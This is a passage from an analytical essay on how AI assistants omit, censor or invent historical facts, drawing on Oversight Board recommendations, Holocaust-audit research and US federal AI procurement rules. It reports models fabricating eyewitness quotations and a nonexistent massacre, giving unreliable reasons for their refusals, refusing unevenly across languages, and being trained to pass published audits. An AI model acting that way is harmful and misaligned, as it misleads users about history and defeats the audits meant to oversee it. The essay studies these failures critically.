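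Laws about the same event can conflict. In 2005, Turkish prosecutors charged the novelist Orhan Pamuk with insulting the nation after he told a Swiss newspaper about the killing of a million Armenians. They later dropped the case. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted the Turkish politician Doğu Perinçek of denying the Armenian genocide, although the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2015 that the conviction violated his freedom of expression. An assistant that tried to obey both countries' laws everywhere in 2007 could not have affirmed or denied the genocide.

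The Oversight Board recommends that AI companies learn from a partial solution used by social media companies. When a law conflicts with human rights standards, social media companies sometimes hide a post only in the country where the law applies. An assistant could likewise refuse to answer a question for users in Turkey but answer it for users in Germany. In the Board's test, the models often refused because of the country the question was about, even though the user was in Australia.

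Blocking answers by country stops one government's law from restricting users everywhere. A legal duty may excuse the company for blocking them, but people in that country still don't get an answer, including a student in Turkey who wants to know what happened in 1915.

### Private lives and the right to be remembered

Perpetrators took many of the surviving photographs of Holocaust victims, who could not consent. Some survivors agreed to specific uses of their testimony long before AI models could learn from it. An assistant can protect such people by leaving out a name or an intimate photograph while still describing the crime. Makhortykh asks whether the same protection should extend to perpetrators and their relatives, but does not settle the question. There is a stronger case for withholding the names of a guard's grandchildren than for withholding his role in a massacre, which is part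 of the event.

In *The Right to Be Remembered*, Zhavoronkov, Wilczok and Yampolskiy (2025) argue for giving more weight to memory. They propose a right that would require AI companies to reduce omissions and keep people's contributions to science, culture and society accessible. This proposed right conflicts with the right to erasure in Article 17 of the EU's data protection law, which sometimes lets people have even accurate information about themselves deleted.

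Deleting a fact from a trained model is much harder than removing a link from a search engine, because the model doesn't store the fact in one place. "Machine unlearning" methods require a lot of computation, are imperfect, and can damage the rest of the model. Zhavoronkov and colleagues conclude that collective memory should take precedence over individual requests for erasure from these models.

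Zhavoronkov and colleagues probably overstate the conflict, since the law makes exceptions for historical research, as they acknowledge. The hard cases mainly concern living people, such as a woman who survived wartime rape and does not want an assistant to name her. A filter could block her name without altering the model, but it would also block answers about anyone else with that name. Zhavoronkov and colleagues also want models to absorb the entire digital legacy of the dead, which could expose living relatives who appear in old letters and messages. The right they propose has no legal force.

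### Weak evidence and invented facts

An assistant that has little information about an event can do more harm by answering than by refusing. When researchers asked Google's Bard about the 1941 massacres in Liubar, it used details from the better-known killings at Babyn Yar and so made false claims about how the victims died and whether Ukrainian collaborators took part. Bard also invented eyewitness quotations, and ChatGPT described a "Holocaust by drowning", a mass murder campaign that never happened. Makhortykh warns that once people know AI can fabricate evidence, deniers can more easily dismiss real testimony as fake.

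An assistant should stay silent for lack of evidence when a statement's expected harm exceeds its expected benefit. Suppose a true statement is worth 1 to the reader, a false one does harm *h*, and silence is worth 0. If the assistant has a probability *p* of being right, the statement's expected value is *p* − (1 − *p*)*h*, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *h*/(1 + *h*). If a false statement does twice as much harm as a true one does good, the assistant should speak only when it is more than about 67% likely to be right. If a false statement does four times as much harm, the threshold is 80%.

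The threshold applies to each statement, not to the whole answer. If an assistant is 99% sure that soldiers killed civilians in Beijing in 1989 but only 40% sure of any particular death toll, it should report the killings and give a range for the number of dead. It should use the same threshold for events that governments commemorate and events they would rather forget.

Zhavoronkov and colleagues cite experiments in which models learned to withhold judgement when the evidence was insufficient. This approach works only if a model can estimate how likely it is to be right, which may be hardest for little-known events.

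Pressure on companies to reduce refusals could lead to more invented facts. In the 2023 audit of answers about the Holocaust in Ukraine, Bard refused 1% of prompts in English and more than 30% in Russian. Its Russian answers were often inaccurate, so there is little reason to think the missing ones would have been reliable if Google had closed the gap by making Bard answer everything.

An assistant that refuses fewer questions can also end up repeating more of a government's version of history. Yandex's Alice answered every question in Russian about the war in Ukraine, but usually repeated Kremlin propaganda. A single account can also become dominant without government involvement. Makhortykh points out that when companies favour authoritative sources to correct bias and errors, they may reduce the history of the Holocaust to what a few trusted sources cover.

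### Telling users that something is missing

The Oversight Board recommends that AI companies tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has blocked or influenced an answer. The notice should name the country and the restriction. The Board also wants companies to:

- disclose how they respond to government requests that affect a model, from training to release;
- publish a policy for demands that conflict with human rights law;
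- look for restrictions that a model has learned unintentionally, and correct them;
- explain their safety measures to the businesses and governments that build on their models.

Such notices have a precedent. On the Board's advice, Meta began in 2024 to tell users why it had removed their posts, including when a government had requested the removal. A notice in an assistant could encourage more users to look elsewhere after a refusal.

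Notices would work best for refusals that come from filters, because the software can record which rule blocked the answer. A refusal learned in post-training leaves no such record, and the model's own explanation can't replace it, since the Board found that models' stated reasons for refusing were unreliable. Notices would also miss most omissions, because no rule blocks anything when a model describes a protest without mentioning the deaths. A government that orders a company to withhold an answer can also forbid the company from disclosing this.

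A vaguely worded notice, like the one Google shows on European searches for a name, gives users little information. El Touny proposes briefly explaining each refusal and offering an alternative where possible.

She also suggests giving milder or partial answers instead of outright refusals, but a partial answer is an omission unless it is labeled as partial. Another of her proposals would let people unlock sensitive material with optional identity checks or face recognition. This could endanger someone researching a massacre while living under the government that committed it, because the check could create a record of who had asked.

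The Board can make binding decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, but its recommendations to AI companies are not binding.

### Published rates, audits and training sources

If Google had published Bard's refusal rates by language in 2023, Russian speakers could have seen that they were getting fewer answers than English speakers. But a company could lower its refusal rates by giving answers that leave out key facts, so it should also publish how often its answers include them. If the company chooses the questions itself, it can improve both figures by asking about uncontroversial events.

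Independent auditors can choose harder questions and repeat them to detect changes that a company hasn't announced. If they publish the questions, developers can train a model to pass the test, but if they don't, nobody else can check whether the test was fair. One solution is to publish each set after using it and write new questions for the next round. Auditors also have no agreed standard for a good result. Makhortykh notes that the industry has not established how AI systems should handle information on socially important subjects.

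Disclosing training sources would help explain what an audit finds. Suppose an assistant says nothing about the killings in Liubar. If researchers could search its training data and found hundreds of accurate documents about the killings, a lack of training data would be an unlikely explanation for the silence. A list of websites would be much less useful, because it wouldn't show which pages the developer had filtered out. Full access to the data would raise copyright and privacy problems, and it still wouldn't show what the model had learned to avoid in post-training.

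### Supplying the missing history

An assistant can help determined readers by linking to archives and to accounts that disagree with its own, but people rarely click on the sources in AI summaries, so the answer itself needs to describe any important disagreement. For example, Poland's parliament has called the killing of Poles in Volhynia in 1943 and 1944 a genocide, while some Ukrainian historians treat it as part of a two-sided conflict. An assistant can explain both positions and still state that Ukrainian nationalists killed tens of thousands of Polish civilians. Denial of the killings would not deserve equal space. Makhortykh recommends the same approach to the Holocaust, with room for different experiences and national histories but not for denial.

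Developers can also retrain open models to answer questions they used to avoid. Interpretic's edited version of Qwen was much less censored than the original, according to an automated judge. But retraining helps only people who use the new version, and the developer decides which silences to correct. A company that retrains a Chinese model to discuss Tiananmen may not check the model's answers about Guinea. If the original training data lacked the facts, retraining may also make the model answer more often without adding those facts.

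Digitising neglected archives would add facts that models never had. The Arolsen Archives in Germany hold information on about 17.5 million people, including victims and survivors of Nazi persecution. The archives have used AI to help index prisoner and transfer lists that took people a long time to process. Makhortykh recommends training AI systems on sources from more countries and in more languages so that the systems have fewer gaps to fill with invented details.

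Zhavoronkov and colleagues cite a study showing how uneven digital records can be. Of 496,665 biomedical articles published between 1966 and 2015, about 40% had a digital object identifier, a permanent code that helps people and software find a publication. The share was 46% to 57% for countries such as the United States and Britain, but at most 2% for Russia, Ukraine and Thailand. Articles without a code may still be online, and medical journals differ from historical archives, so the figures don't measure how much of each country's history is missing.

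Digitisation cannot recover events that nobody recorded or documents that a regime destroyed. It may reinforce the perpetrators' view if only their files survive. A single scanned court file would also be of little use to an assistant that doesn't search the web.

### Who decides what is accurate

Most of these remedies require someone to judge which facts are central and which accounts are false. The Oversight Board largely avoids this question by judging restrictions on speech under human rights law rather than judging the accuracy of historical accounts. The UNESCO report advises developers to involve historians, educators, Holocaust survivors and their descendants, and the wider Jewish community, though its advice is not binding. This is a reasonable way to judge answers about the Holocaust, which historians have studied in great depth. For Volhynia, Polish and Ukrainian reviewers might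 disagree, and a developer would still have to decide what to do.

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers in pictures. The order requires the language models that US federal agencies buy to be truthful and to "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". They must also acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

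These are sensible aims, but a truthful answer can still omit an event. An agency's chatbot could describe the growth of Tulsa, Oklahoma, in the early 20th century without saying anything false, yet never mention that a white mob killed dozens, perhaps hundreds, of Black residents in 1921. The objectivity requirement might apply to such an omission even if the truthfulness requirement does not.

In December 2025, the government's budget office, OMB, told agencies how to apply the order. Its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), does not define historical accuracy and leaves each agency to determine whether a model complies. A critique published by Lawfare says it is unclear how OMB expects a language model to determine whether an analysis is accurate. Judgements of accuracy may also be political. Trump has since ordered warning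 signs outside the National Museum of American History, according to Al Bawaba's *Trump launches new push against US history* (2026), so his administration's idea of accurate history may differ from that of the museum's historians.

OMB's guidance could nevertheless make some silences visible. Agencies must ask suppliers for basic documents about a model and give staff a way to report answers that break the rules. They may also ask which kinds of output the filters restrict, how the model performs in different languages, and whether the supplier changed the model to comply with another government's regulations. The last question could reveal Chinese restrictions on history, but it does not cover changes made to satisfy the US federal government.

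The order remains in force, but agencies are applying it differently. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that a Pentagon memo of 20 October 2026 treats compliance as mandatory and supplies contract language that its departments can adapt. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many federal agencies, has softened its wording. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had raised concerns about the GSA's draft contract clause, including its "unbiased AI principles".

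The final clause mostly drops that phrase. It requires only "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy, without the word "historical" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government can still test models for truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses, and can suspend their use at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

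None of this directly regulates the assistants the public uses, although a company might make the same changes to them. OMB's guidance will expire on 11 December 2027 unless its director decides otherwise.
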